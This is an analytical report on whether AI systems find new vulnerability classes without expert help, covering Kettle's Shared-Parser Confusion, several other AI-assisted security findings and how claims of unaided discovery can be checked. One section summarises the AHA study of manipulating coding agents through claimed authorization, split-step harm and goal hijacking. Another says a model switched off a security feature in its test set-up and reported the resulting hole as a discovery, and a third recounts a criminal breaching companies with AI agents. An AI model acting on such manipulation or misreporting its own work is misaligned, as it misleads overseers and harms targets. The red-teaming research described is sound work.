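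The summary, which credits Shared-Parser Confusion to bringing the researcher back into the process, is also somewhat at odds with the paper. According to the paper, the discovery came from Kettle's attempt to automate the cascade, and the model wrote the crucial sentence before he judged it. He contributed mainly before and after the analysis, whereas he was involved throughout the chain that led to Apache Traffic Server.

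### Three ways to divide the credit

Kettle considers Shared-Parser Confusion a joint discovery, saying "Neither of us would have discovered it alone." The HTTP Terminator proposed it, and he validated it.

The half of that sentence about Kettle is quite convincing. He had seen servers obey Set-Cookie in requests and knew that the byteranges label worked on many websites. By his account, he had not connected these facts until he read the model's analysis. He might have done so eventually, but he had had the evidence for some time.

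The half about the system is harder to assess. The model stated the general idea, so in one sense it made the discovery alone, but it had no way to act on the idea. Kettle had given the system no test for ideas outside desync, so they went into a list for him to read. He attributes the limits of autonomous cascades partly to the design of his evaluation system and partly to the power of the models. If the design was the main obstacle here, a later version might not need him at this step. A better list would not have helped, though, if the model could not tell that the sentence stating this idea was more important than the hundreds around it.

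The case for crediting the model is that it supplied both the explanation and the generalisation, and that an automated search had already proved the trigger on live websites. If a junior colleague had done all that, we would not credit the discovery to their boss. But a junior colleague who understood the idea would have said it was important and tested it. The model sometimes stated the idea and sometimes left it out, and nothing suggests that it considered this the best idea in the set. Kettle's rule that an unproven desync idea is only a lead also counts against crediting the model, because the trials covered the label and not response features in general.

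Most of what Kettle contributed is too general to make him the sole discoverer of Shared-Parser Confusion. He built the system and used his judgement to choose the material, design the oracle and ask the model to look for wider consequences, which it did. But a supervisor who chooses the topic, provides the equipment and teaches a student how to think about results has not discovered whatever the student finds. Kettle's instructions didn't mention parsers, or the difference between requests and responses.

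Kettle's judgement is a stronger argument for crediting him. If the model produced a thousand or more explanations and he picked out the only one of great importance, choosing it was a large part of the work. How large depends on how good the others were, but he quotes only a few lines of the model's analysis, so readers can't tell whether the idea stood out immediately or was hard to pick out from hundreds of plausible but wrong ones.

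The evidence best fits a joint discovery, in which the model produced the idea and Kettle recognized that it was true and important. Because an expert had to interpret the result, this was not unaided discovery even in the narrower sense. It came close, though, because an expert who only had to read a list and choose from it would be doing much less than Kettle did in the Apache cascade.

Most outside commentary also credits the model and the specialist jointly. PentesterLab's *AI as a research partner, not a replacement* (2026) expresses this view in its title. WorldPing's *The Most Dangerous AI Hacking Techniques Still Have Humans in the Loop*, a brief on a WIRED article with the same headline, stresses how effective AI becomes when combined with human expertise. Both respond to Kettle's account, so neither is independent evidence for it.

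### Is it a class yet?

In its summary, PortSwigger calls Shared-Parser Confusion a new class of vulnerability. In the body of the paper, Kettle contrasts Tsai's work with an attack class that works across different servers, implying that he has found one. In the closing section, he calls it a "novel attack concept" that will probably lead to many notable attacks in the coming years. "Novel attack concept" is more cautious and closer to what he has shown.

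A vulnerability class needs a shared cause, and a clear candidate here is the code that servers use for both requests and responses. But Kettle observed how websites behaved from the outside, and the paper does not examine the code of any affected server. A programmer could make the same mistake without using the same code for both, for example by writing a separate check for the label and forgetting to limit it to responses. Shared code is a plausible cause, and anyone could check it by reading the source code of an affected open-source server.

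The mistake must also recur in unrelated products. The byteranges label is good evidence of this, because it worked on several different servers. But the claim covers any response feature, and Kettle demonstrates serious harm with only one. Set-Cookie shows the same behaviour, but with no reported attack. By comparison, when Linhart and colleagues introduced request smuggling, they reported more than two dozen vulnerable pairings of products.

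Whether earlier work already describes Shared-Parser Confusion depends on how broadly one defines the class. In *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, Momot, Bratus and colleagues divide the common patterns in input-handling bugs into two groups. In the first, a program fails to check that its input is what it assumes. In the second, which they call a parser differential, two parts of a system interpret the same input differently. A server that obeys a response feature in a request has failed to check its input, so Shared-Parser Confusion fits the first group. But that group is so broad that if fitting it meant a bug had already been described, hardly any input-handling bug could count as new.

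Shared-Parser Confusion is nearly the reverse of a parser differential or an "Interpretation Conflict" (the parent of MITRE's entry on request smuggling), though both look like closer matches. GCVE's *Interpretation Conflict*, a copy of the MITRE entry of that name with linked records, defines the weakness as one product handling inputs or steps differently from another, and lists 289 vulnerabilities under it. In Shared-Parser Confusion, one parser treats two different kinds of message as if they were the same, which is a mistake even if no second product is involved. When this leads to a desync, the confusion inside one server causes the conflict between the two.

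That is a good argument for treating Shared-Parser Confusion as separate. It is also broader than the desync classes Kettle usually names. If it holds up, it would be closer to what MITRE records as a base-level weakness, because it describes a specific mistake and suggests how to look for it.

No other researcher seems to have published an independent example or a serious criticism of Shared-Parser Confusion since August 2026. A few months is not long, given that request smuggling attracted little work for almost a decade. The most useful next result would be a different response feature that causes real harm when sent in a request to servers from unrelated developers, with source code showing that the shared parser is at fault.

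## What do other experiments show about the operator's skill?

Kettle is a leading expert working in his own field, so his experiment can't show what a less skilled person would have achieved. Other published cases involve a wider range of operators, from specialists in web protocols to an amateur criminal. They suggest that people with little security expertise can now use AI to find vulnerabilities of known kinds, but that the more original results still come from specialists.

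### One researcher, four methods

In *Testing AI for Vulnerability Research*, the security researcher xclow3n describes about a week and a half of work with four methods. He had no formal background in AI and had never seriously used it for vulnerability research, but he knew how to build and attack web systems.

His first method resembled Kettle's. A model searched the HTTP specifications for contradictions and vague rules and generated odd requests, which xclow3n tried on 23 servers in his own lab. He got 55 findings and confirmed that an attacker could exploit eight of them. In one case, a proxy read a length as a decimal number while the server behind it read the same digits in base 8. Most of the examples he gives are request smuggling.

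The model found the servers' mistakes, but xclow3n says he found every exploitable combination himself, by working out which proxy would pass a given request on to which server. Kettle's system didn't have to find combinations, because it tested live websites where a front-end and a back-end were already combined. Some of xclow3n's skill was therefore needed because the servers were tested separately.

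One finding came closer to a new class of vulnerability. Sixteen servers and six proxies made the same mistake in reading an optional note attached to parts of a request's body. But most of them misread it in the same way, so their readings did not conflict, and xclow3n found no proper way to exploit the mistake.

His second method used the most specialist knowledge but produced the least useful results. He trained one model on about 24,000 examples of flaws and attacks, trained another on the target's code, and used Anthropic's Opus to direct both. They found 53 confirmed bugs in 12 parsers for XML, a format for structured data. None was worth reporting, because the applications he checked did not use the parsers in a way that made the bugs dangerous.

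The other two methods were tested on software for SAML, a standard that lets people log in to many services with one account. In one, a model proposed 38 specific weaknesses in a SAML library and the packages it depends on. Twelve were real but had little practical effect. In the other, xclow3n's tool SECRA compiled 100 past vulnerabilities, 149 attack techniques and 25 risky code patterns, and a model checked a library against them one at a time. This produced 18 findings in a mature library, but only one was worth reporting. In a library that had received little scrutiny, it found 14 confirmed vulnerabilities in 20 minutes, including two that let an attacker forge a login.

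The operator and the method were the same in both runs, so the target probably made the difference. Two libraries are a small sample, but xclow3n also concludes from all four methods that the choice of target mattered more than how sophisticated the models were. He also had to check every result, because a model would sometimes switch off a security feature in its own test set-up and report the resulting hole as a discovery. The vulnerabilities he lists belong to familiar classes, as expected from a method based mainly on past vulnerabilities.

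### Reading every file

Eddie Zhang tested several AI tools on a vulnerability he already knew about in phpIPAM, a web application for managing network addresses. The flaw was unpublished, so the models could not have memorised it. PentesterLab (2026) reports that Semgrep, a conventional code scanner, missed it. Strix, an autonomous hacking agent, also missed it after almost 12 hours and 60 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The most advanced models found it inconsistently.

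A model running on local hardware found the flaw every time. Its harness made it go through the program file by file, which used 120 million tokens. Almost every model Zhang tried recognised the flaw once it reached the right file, and the agents that missed it apparently had not looked in the right place. Going through a list of files takes patience and computing time but very little knowledge of security.

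Zhang knew the answer, so he could in principle have adjusted the harness until it succeeded. This is less of a concern because the same harness then found a previously unknown flaw in another program, myVesta, within eight hours. Both discoveries were instances of known classes of vulnerability. MITRE's *PHPIPAM Authenticated LFI* (2026) lists the first under an existing type of weakness, in which a PHP program lets a user influence which file it loads. Reading one file at a time would help less with a fault such as HTTP desync, which arises between two programs.

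The failed Strix run is weak evidence about autonomous agents in general. *Agentic AI pentesting with Strix* (theartificialq, 2026) tested the tool with 18 models and found that most of the cheap ones gave similarly mediocre results, while the clearly better ones cost noticeably more. In one attempt with an Anthropic model, the tool hit a usage limit 105 times, and someone had to restart it by hand each time.

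Operators also give the AI access to its targets, which can take more work than providing any insight into vulnerabilities. Joseph Thacker and a colleague spent five months building an agent that reported 126 vulnerabilities, and the recipients had accepted or were still assessing 77 of them. At one point the agent used 80% of its tokens trying to log in to websites. To keep it logged in, they set up a dedicated computer with a real browser, which PentesterLab considers their biggest improvement.

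Quentin Kaiser did similar preparation before an agent analysed a Netgear cable modem. According to PentesterLab, he gave the agent access to the hardware, debugging tools and guidance about the device. The agent could then find vulnerabilities and write working exploits.

### A flaw that looked harmless

Vinyl Cache, formerly Varnish Cache, stores web pages and serves them on behalf of other servers. It accepts requests in HTTP/2 and translates them into the older HTTP/1.1 for those servers. *My Cousin Vinyl (CVE-2026-50052)* (Lam, 2026) describes how Lam found a flaw in that translation. Lam works at Calif, the start-up that later announced the Java flaw.

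He began by asking Claude Opus 4.7 which parts of the program a stranger could reach without logging in. The model divided the code among subagents. The program recognised certain headers by comparing only as many letters as it had received, so it accepted a shortened name as the full one. The first subagent to read this code assumed the comparison worked. Another noticed the mistake but concluded it could only crash a process, which would then recover.

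Lam passed the work to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and asked for a flaw that corrupted memory or exposed customers' data. Mythos Preview avoided the crash in a way that left an empty line in the middle of the translated request. In HTTP/1.1 an empty line marks the end of the headers, so the back-end stopped reading them too early. This caused a desync that could expose other visitors' login details.

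Lam's published instructions mention neither the comparison nor request smuggling. He chose the target and the models, and he asked for a more serious flaw than a crash. A novice could have asked for that too, though someone with Lam's experience would have a better idea of when it was worth asking.

People had also underrated this bug. Dridi Boukelmoune, one of the program's maintainers, had written a fix seven months before Lam's report. It went into a related project, where nobody realised the bug was a security problem. The Vinyl Cache project's acknowledgement on Openwall credits Lam's report and notes that Boukelmoune had already found the fix independently. GCVE (2026) lists the flaw under MITRE's number for request smuggling, so it is another instance of a known class.

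Here a subagent understated what it had found and a stronger model corrected it, which complicates xclow3n's view that models always exaggerate their findings. PentesterLab reports that in work by OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits on the compression library zlib, GPT-5.5-Cyber produced a crash and then judged that an attacker was unlikely to be able to cause it in practice. Models seem able to take over some of the work of judging a flaw's impact, at least when they can test it.

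### A new attack made from two old ones

In June 2026 Calif published an attack that can make web servers unavailable by filling their memory. *Codex Discovered a Hidden HTTP/2 Bomb* (Luong, Phan and Lam, 2026) explains that OpenAI's coding agent Codex read the servers' code and combined two techniques known for about ten years.

HTTP/2 saves space by letting a browser send a header once and refer to it afterwards with a single byte. The server rebuilds the full header each time. A compression bomb abuses this by sending thousands of references, so a small request uses a lot of memory. The other technique keeps the server from finishing its reply, so the server can't free that memory.

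```
Compression bomb:  few bytes sent -> much memory used
Stalled reply:     server can't finish -> memory stays in use
Together:          memory fills up -> server stops responding
```

Servers already limited the total size of the headers they would rebuild. Codex's version gets around this limit by using almost empty headers. The records that the server keeps about each header take up most of the memory, and the limit does not count them. Against two of the servers, one client could fill 32 gigabytes of memory in roughly 20 seconds.

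Of the cases here, this attack comes closest to being a new class. It works on five major server products, which Luong and colleagues attribute to the specification, which covers how much memory a small message can use but not how long an attacker can keep that memory occupied. But they also say that "None of this is completely new" and cite compression bombs from 2016 and 2025. By the tests this report uses, the attack is a new technique in a known class.

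It is unclear how much the operator contributed. The title credits Codex, but the list of credits names Quang Luong as the person who discovered the exploit, and the post doesn't describe his instructions to Codex. Expertise alone had not been enough to find the attack. A colleague who reviewed the compression scheme for Google in 2012 writes in the epilogue that he never considered the attack.

Calif's researchers had AI work from fixes that other developers had already published, and in this way found that three of the five products were vulnerable. Linhart and colleagues worked one pairing at a time to show that a mistake recurs across products. Showing this seems to be getting much easier, at least once someone has published a good example.

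### A loop that tests its own explanations

In most of these cases, a person had to decide at some point what a result meant. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) automated much of that step in a different field, the manipulation of AI agents. They targeted Claude Code and Codex, two agents that can change files and run commands. An attacker can give such an agent misleading instructions directly or place them in a web page or file that it will read.

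Their system, AHA, uses several agents in a loop. One proposes why an attack might work and states what evidence would disprove that explanation, before another agent designs the attack. AHA runs the attack in a sealed environment, where the benchmark's test decides whether the target did something harmful. A third agent compares the result with the explanation and marks the explanation as confirmed, refuted or inconclusive. Every ten rounds, a critic with no memory of the earlier work looks for gaps and for successes that exploit a weakness in the scoring.

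The order matters because it is easy to invent a reason for a success afterwards. AHA also requires repeated evidence. An explanation needs at least three confirmations, at least one of them from a successful attack, and must satisfy this condition:

```
(confirmations + 1) / (conclusive tests + 2)  >=  0.6
```

Three confirmations in four tests give 4/6, or 0.67, which is enough. Three in five give 4/7, or 0.57, which is not.

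One explanation that passed is that an agent may accept a claim of ownership as proof of permission. If so, the attack should work when nothing else checks permission. Seeing the agent verify ownership would refute the explanation. AHA recorded eight confirmations and no refutations.

Mao and colleagues ran the loop in 18 settings, one for each combination of the two agents, three language models and three benchmarks. The loop produced 117 explanations, which fall into eight families. The largest is claimed authorization, with 29 explanations. The next, with 23, is harm split across steps, where each action looks harmless but together they remove a safeguard. Other families include forged signs of trust and hijacking the agent's goal.

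The researchers then froze the explanations and tested them on cases that had not been used in the loop, with one attack per case. These attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time, against 32.8% for the best of five automated alternatives. The comparison somewhat favors AHA, because it used Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 while most of the alternatives used Qwen-3.7-Max. When the researchers ran AHA with Qwen-3.7-Max on one target, it tied with the best alternative tested on one benchmark, led by one point on another and led by almost 11 points on the third. They left the strongest alternative out of this second comparison.

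The benchmarks' own published attacks, which needed no search, succeeded about 37% of the time on average across the same benchmarks and agents. AHA's average was about ten points higher, though the published attacks did slightly better on one of the three benchmarks.

The evidence that the explanations themselves helped is stronger. When Mao and colleagues removed the requirement to state what would refute an explanation, success fell by about 13 points on average. In one setting, removing the critic hardly changed success during the search but reduced success on unseen cases by almost 18 points.

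The eight families meet two of the three conditions for a class reasonably well. Each has a proposed cause, and many of the explanations carry over between systems. The claimed-authorization family appeared in 15 of the 18 settings. On one benchmark, explanations found with one model kept an average of 88% of their success when the target used a different model. But the fictional-reframing family appeared in only two settings, and explanations from one benchmark succeeded only 7.7% of the time on another.

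The families probably do not meet the novelty condition. Fraudsters used false claims of authority and harmless-looking steps long before AI agents existed, and ordinary software often acts without checking permission. Mao and colleagues present the families as reasons why agents fail, and claim novelty for the method. The families are better described as a tested classification of mostly familiar weaknesses.

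AHA's method still matters to the question of new classes. Osiris and Transynther could find leaks in processors, but people had to explain them. AHA proposes a cause in words, tests it and discards it if the evidence is poor, with no person steering the run. For Shared-Parser Confusion, a similar loop might have tested the idea that Kettle's system only listed. It would still have needed a reliable test of harm, which AHA got from the benchmarks, along with the targets and the kinds of harm to look for.

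### A novice who breached fourteen companies

The least skilled operator on record is a criminal who installed AI agents on a server he had broken into. The server's owner copied his working directory, and the files reached OALABS, a group that analyses malicious software. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* is based on more than 1,000 recorded sessions, so it gives an unusually direct view of what the operator contributed.

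Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes an attacker who gave an AI agent mostly a list of targets and vague requests. The researchers it quotes think the agent supplied much of the structure and technical skill he lacked. The agent examined the targets, wrote exploits and collected data. The records document breaches of at least 14 companies but contain no evidence that he made money from them.

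SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* reports that the hacker's agent looked up publicly documented flaws in the services it found, so he didn't need a new vulnerability, let alone a new class. His success shows that an agent lets a novice exploit known vulnerabilities with very little skill. It doesn't show whether he could have found a new one, because he had no reason to try while known flaws still worked.

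Some evidence suggests that novices can do more. The security company Forescout reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities without complex instructions, and considers the models accessible to inexperienced attackers. Forescout also found four unknown flaws in OpenNDS, software for Wi-Fi login pages, including one its own analysts had missed, but its specialists ran that search, partly with their own additions to an existing harness. Cisco's Talos group studied chat logs that criminals had accidentally exposed, and Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that hackers of all skill levels were using models to find exploitable vulnerabilities.

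### Why the cases don't give a clean comparison

| Case | Operator | Model or agent | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xclow3n | Security researcher new to AI | Several, including Opus | Web servers, XML parsers and SAML libraries | Instances |
| phpIPAM | Tester who knew the flaw | Several, most reliably a local model | One web application | A known instance, found again |
| Vinyl Cache | Specialist at Calif | Opus 4.7, then Mythos Preview | One web cache | An instance |
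| HTTP/2 attack | Specialists at Calif | Codex | Five web servers | A technique |
| AHA | Academic team | Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | AI agents | Explanations in eight mostly familiar families |
| OALABS | Novice | Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex | At least 14 companies | Use of published instances |

The results become more original as the operators become more expert, but other factors change too. The novice used older models than Lam did and wanted to break into companies, whereas Lam was looking for an unknown flaw in one program. With the novice's models, Lam might have got no further than a crash. Specialists are also more likely to attempt original research and to publish it when it works.

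Results may well differ more between targets and harnesses than between operators. The same person, with the same method, found one reportable flaw in one SAML library and 14 confirmed flaws in another. In Zhang's test, whether a model found the flaw reliably depended on the harness. Published benchmarks don't solve this problem. In *Web App Pentesting in the AI Era* (2026), a tester at the security firm Include Security points out that no benchmark matches all the variables in any individual's real circumstances, and that those variables are changing rapidly.

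The cases fit two explanations about equally well. Specialists may get more original results because they know what to ask and which answers to pursue, or because they have better models, more time and an interest in finding something new. If the second explanation is right, a patient amateur with the same resources could do nearly as well. The novice's logs don't show which explanation is right, because he was never looking for anything new.

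## How can a claim of unaided discovery be checked and repeated?

Anyone who announces that an AI system made a discovery by itself is claiming that the flaw is real, that the idea behind it is new, and that the search needed no expert. People often take evidence for one of these claims as evidence for all three. For instance, a patched vulnerability with a CVE number was almost certainly real, but the system may have found it by a well-known method while a specialist directed every step.

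### What the usual evidence establishes

| Evidence | The flaw is real | The idea is new | No expert was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE record | Good, especially from the vendor | Almost none | Almost none |
| Maintainer's confirmation | Strong, for that product | Weak | None |
| Full logs | Some, if they include the tests | Some, if they show what the model was given | Strong for the run, weak for the harness |
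| Released code | Lets others test the claim | None | Shows what the designer built in |
| Controlled test | Strong, if it requires proof on real software | Strong, if the answer was secret | Strong, if it compares operators |

A vendor that issues a CVE record for its own software in effect admits the flaw. Researchers and bounty programmes can also issue records, but theirs are weaker evidence. The record usually includes a type of weakness from MITRE's existing list, so the first vulnerability in a new class would be listed under an existing type.

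The records also contain little information about who did the work. According to *SoK*, only 43% of the records published in 2026 name a finder, and between 2.4% and 2.8% in each quarter name an AI system. The true share of flaws found with AI is probably higher, because most records don't mention the finder's tools. Even when a record credits an AI system, the operator's role is unknown. The Apache Traffic Server flaw found in Kettle's project has a CVE number, and he took part in every step that led to it.

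Maintainers can usually tell whether a reported behaviour is a flaw, because they know their own program. But they see only the report, not the search that produced it, and they may not know whether other products contain the same mistake. Their silence is little evidence that a report is wrong. By November 2026, according to *SoK*, maintainers had fixed only 5% of the 3,216 reports Anthropic had sent them directly, but they may not have reached many of the others yet.

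Independent discovery is also good evidence that a flaw is real, because separate groups are unlikely to report the same flaw by mistake. ITPro's *AI discovers another decade-old security flaw* describes a serious vulnerability in nginx, a widely used web server. The AI platform Xint identified it first, and teams at Rapid7 and Wiz Research found it independently. Their agreement doesn't show that the flaw belongs to a new class, however. It was caused by an integer underflow, an arithmetic error that programmers have known about for decades.

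Logs are the best evidence of what the operator contributed, because one question can contain most of an idea. Calif's *Claude + Humans vs nginx* reproduces part of an exchange about a different nginx flaw. A person asked whether a file path could be long when nginx stored it but short when the operating system looked it up. Claude tried several ways to make such a path, but nginx shortened the path each time. Claude then tried a configuration setting that turns off some of the shortening. Calif calls the person's question the one that mattered. A reader who saw only the result might credit Claude with the whole idea.

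A log of one successful run can't show that AI found a vulnerability unaided, because the team may have discarded many failed runs and an expert may have picked out the success. *SoK* recommends that finders who use AI publish how many targets and reports each result came from. Teams also need to publish the harness code with their logs, because the logs start after the harness is built and don't show what its designer put into it.

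The same survey grades evidence on three levels. E1 is the builder's own report, E2 is a report with details that others can check, such as named targets or logs, and E3 is confirmation by an independent party. Each result gets a single grade, which can mislead. For example, the outside firms that confirmed most of Mythos Preview's findings could confirm that the flaws were real, but they were in a poor position to say how little Anthropic's staff had steered the model. METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face comes closer to the evidence needed for the third claim, because it examined the agents' behaviour and reasoning.

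### New to whom?

The less an operator knows about a field, the more easily they can mistake an old idea for a new one. Kettle calls this a hazard for anyone who uses AI to explore an unfamiliar topic, because his system's best early ideas were old but obscure. Under the wider reading of "without a skilled human operator", no expert takes part at any point, so nobody involved can tell whether the result is new.

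An expert can judge the result without having helped to find it, as long as the system has already picked it out and explained what is new about it.

Experts can compare an idea only with what people have made public. Kettle had tested a technique of his own but never published it, so even a perfect literature search would have missed it. Governments and companies that trade in exploits presumably know other unpublished techniques. *SoK* cites an estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year, which suggests that such knowledge can stay private for a long time. AI may be shortening that time. In October 2026 three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language for websites, within six weeks.

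A careful claim of novelty is therefore a limited one. The security researcher Sean Heelan used OpenAI's o3 model to find a flaw in the part of Linux that shares files over a network. Understanding the flaw requires working out how several simultaneous connections might use the same object after one of them has discarded it. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan wrote that "as far as I'm aware" nobody had publicly discussed a language model finding a vulnerability of that nature before. This limits his claim to public discussions he knew of. He also claimed only a first for language models, not that the kind of flaw was new, and retellings can easily lose that distinction.

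News reports tend to be less careful. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s Codex helps discover HTTP/2 Bomb DoS attack* opens by crediting AI with a new technique, then explains further down that the attack combines two known methods. A reader who stopped after the first paragraph would think Codex had done much more than it did.

### A technique that only Kettle knew

The surest way to rule out copying is to test a model on an idea that nobody has published. Kettle did this early in his project with the protocol ruler, his unpublished technique for detecting whether a front-end server alters a request before passing it on. He calls this the technique rediscovery test.

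Almost every web server rejects a header that is too long, so a tester can use the back-end's length limit to measure changes the front-end makes out of sight. If the front-end rewrites part of a header, the header's length usually changes, and the back-end's limit seems to move. In Kettle's example, the limit came at 64,040 characters of plain text. When he replaced two of those characters with an unusual two-byte sequence, the limit came ten characters earlier, so the front-end must have turned the sequence into something ten bytes longer.

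Kettle then asked language models for a way to detect such changes.

| What he asked | Models | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| How to detect that a front-end changes its input | The best from OpenAI and Anthropic at the time | 0% |
| A narrower question about Unicode text in headers, with one easy answer ruled out | The same | 5% |
| The question with a related technique as a hint | The same | 0% |
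| The question with the hint, asked again shortly before publication | GPT-5.6 Sol | 30% |

The hint was the earlier technique that Kettle had developed into the protocol ruler. Two years before, he had wanted to know whether a server would try to connect to a given address. He sent it a name one character longer than the rules allow and compared its response time with that for a name of legal length. Both techniques use a protocol limit to measure something hidden. The older models failed to identify this similarity and kept proposing ways to time responses.

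These rates reflect a good deal of Kettle's own knowledge. He narrowed the question to header text and excluded an easy answer because he knew which answer he was looking for. The hint supplied even more of his knowledge, since only someone who already had the protocol ruler could know which older technique led to it. In a real search, nobody can choose hints this way. The 0% for the plain question is therefore the best measure of a model without an expert, and Kettle doesn't report how GPT-5.6 Sol did on that question.

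He also gives no score for GPT-5.6 Sol on the narrower question without the hint. The model clearly did better than the older models when they all had the hint, but it is uncertain how much the hint contributed. The hint hardly mattered if GPT-5.6 Sol would have reached 25% without it.

Somebody also had to decide which answers counted as successes. The paper doesn't name a judge, so it was presumably Kettle. A judge who knows the right answer may read it into a vague reply, especially if he also knows which model wrote the reply.

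### How many runs would settle it?

Kettle doesn't say how many times he asked each question, and the meaning of his percentages depends on it. If each run has the same chance p of success and the runs are independent, then for n runs:

```
chance of at least one success = 1 - (1 - p)^n
```

If a model produces the idea in 5% of runs, a researcher needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At 30%, the researcher needs 9. Ten runs would therefore probably be enough to see the idea from GPT-5.6 Sol. With the older models, a researcher who stopped after ten runs would have a 60% chance of never seeing it and might conclude that they couldn't produce it.

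Failure is also hard to interpret. If a model fails in all of 20 runs, its true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, because a model with that rate would fail all 20 runs about 5% of the time.

A score of 5% implies at least about 20 runs, since one success in fewer runs would give a higher score. If Kettle asked each question 20 times, the 5% was a single success, and the fall to 0% with the hint was the loss of that success. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 36% chance of failing all 20 runs, so the fall could easily be luck. With 100 runs per question, that chance would be 0.6%, and the fall would be convincing.

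The fall was one of Kettle's reasons for giving the HTTP Terminator such short fragments of text. His better evidence that a hint can mislead a model is that the models' answers consistently focused on timing, which a reader can see without any statistics.

The rise to 30% is better supported. With 20 runs per question, it would mean six successes against none for the older models, a gap that chance alone would produce only about 2% of the time. With 10 runs, it would mean three against none, which chance would produce about 20% of the time.

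An AI with a low success rate may still make discoveries, since it is easy to ask it a question 59 times, but someone must then find the right answer among 58 others, most of them wrong. Someone could identify the protocol ruler by trying every suggestion on a server with known behaviour. A proposed new class may take a month to test on unrelated products, and few people would do that for 59 candidates.

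### Why exact repetition is nearly impossible

More runs take care of random output, but other obstacles remain.

Results are hard to repeat when models disappear or change. Kettle names GPT-5.6 Sol but says only that his earlier tests used the best models OpenAI and Anthropic offered at the time, so nobody else can repeat those results exactly. Companies retire old models, limit others to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and can change which security tasks a model will refuse. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are much better for repeating tests because a saved copy doesn't change.

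Targets change too. The owner of a live website should fix a flaw after learning of it, and then nobody can confirm the finding. Kettle also had to conceal the names of most of the sites he tested, and some of his findings depended on one unusual installation.

Finders often withhold technical details until the vendor releases a fix. Anthropic's cryptographic fingerprints are a sensible compromise, but they don't show how the model found the flaw or who helped it.

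Bugs in the harness also make the original run harder to repeat. Someone who fixed the HTTP Terminator and ran it again would more quickly find the triggers that one bug had blocked, but might never find the Apache Traffic Server flaw, which another bug had helped to reveal. Repeating the run exactly would mean keeping the bugs and reproducing the same random choices. The system's logs would help people reconstruct the steps, but Kettle doesn't list them among the things he has released.

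The last obstacle is publication. Kettle's paper explains the protocol ruler, and he has built it into Param Miner, a free PortSwigger tool. Descriptions of the technique may be in the training data of models trained after August 2026, so the rediscovery test no longer works for new models. This doesn't affect the 30% result for GPT-5.6 Sol, because Kettle ran that test before he published. Shared-Parser Confusion has also been published, so a model that proposes it in 2027 may be repeating its training data.

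People can avoid that by attempting the repetition before the original solution is public. *Calif MIE, Part I* describes an attempt to rebuild one of Calif's kernel exploits before Calif had presented it. Twinkle, the AI agent that made the attempt, wrote the account. It ran on the open-weight model Kimi K3 and worked for 43 hours over five days. A planned second part was to compare its reasoning with Calif's solution once that was public. An agent's report on its own work needs checking at least as much as a person's, but this attempt came before Calif's talk, so the agent could not have learned the solution from the talk.

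### Has anyone rerun the HTTP Terminator?

Nobody seems to have published an independent run of the HTTP Terminator since Kettle released its source code in August 2026. Risky Business interviewed him and PentesterLab commented on his method, but neither reports trying the code.

A rerun would be useful even without the original websites. Somebody with permission to test other sites, or with a laboratory of common servers, could check whether the system still produces working triggers without Kettle adding checks and fixing bugs. That would be fairly direct evidence about the narrower meaning of "without a skilled human operator". The result would need careful interpretation, because the released code probably contains improvements Kettle made during the project, and newer models have access to his paper, which describes the triggers that work.

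The first claim is easier to check. Kettle added the most effective triggers to HTTP Request Smuggler, another free PortSwigger tool, so testers can check whether the triggers work without using an AI system. A successful test would confirm that a trigger is real, but would not show who invented it.

Repeating the method in another field would be more informative than running the same code again. Kettle's paper includes a blueprint for this, using the search for new kinds of race condition as its example. A race condition is a fault that depends on which of two events happens first. The researcher would choose a way to test ideas, collect online programming questions that mention races, give these to a model as inspiration, and feed each finding back into the system. If people who know less about their fields than Kettle does about desync got similar results, that would suggest the results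 depend more on the method than on Kettle's expertise. The closest example so far is xclow3n's search of the HTTP specifications, but he worked in Kettle's field and had to find the exploitable combinations himself.

### The OpenBSD flaw, found again by the man who put it there

Niels Provos, a security specialist who has worked at Google and Stripe, carried out the most detailed repetition of a famous AI discovery. Using models that anyone can buy access to, he again found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Anthropic reported with Mythos Preview. Provos had added the faulty code to OpenBSD himself in November 1998. APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, republished his account in August 2026.

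Provos thinks the ability to find such flaws comes largely from the harness. His own harness, built on an open-source framework called IronCurtain, has a coordinating agent that reads a journal of the other agents' work and decides which one runs next. The coordinating agent never reads the program under test. Each agent starts afresh and learns about earlier work from the journal and other saved files.

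Provos pointed an early version of the harness at the old OpenBSD code. An agent running on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 identified the bug by reading the code, but couldn't prove it was real because the harness couldn't start an OpenBSD machine. Provos then worked with Opus 4.6 directly, steering it by hand. The model built a small fuzzer for the one relevant function and found that the fault depended on a difference of two positions in a range of 4.3 billion. It then built a test that reliably crashed a complete OpenBSD system.

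Provos's result is strong evidence that the flaw is real and that commercial models could find and prove it with help. The models had probably not learned the answer in training, since both were on sale before Anthropic announced the flaw. The result is much weaker evidence that they could have made the original discovery, because Provos knew which code was faulty and why, whereas Anthropic's agents had to search a whole operating system. Few people could be better qualified than Provos to steer the models.

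Repeating a discovery after publication can therefore test only a minimum ability. A model that can't find a flaw when someone points it at the right code is very unlikely to find it unaided, but success shows only that the model can complete the last part of the search. Kettle's hint limited his rediscovery test in the same way, because in both cases the person who chose the starting point knew where the search should end.

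Provos improved the harness after this test and says it ran its next investigations without manual steering. It found unreported vulnerabilities and other significant bugs in four widely used open-source projects that people had fuzzed and reviewed for years. These findings are better evidence of unaided discovery because he didn't know about the bugs beforehand. But he was still withholding the project names and bug details while the maintainers prepared repairs, so outsiders couldn't check the findings.

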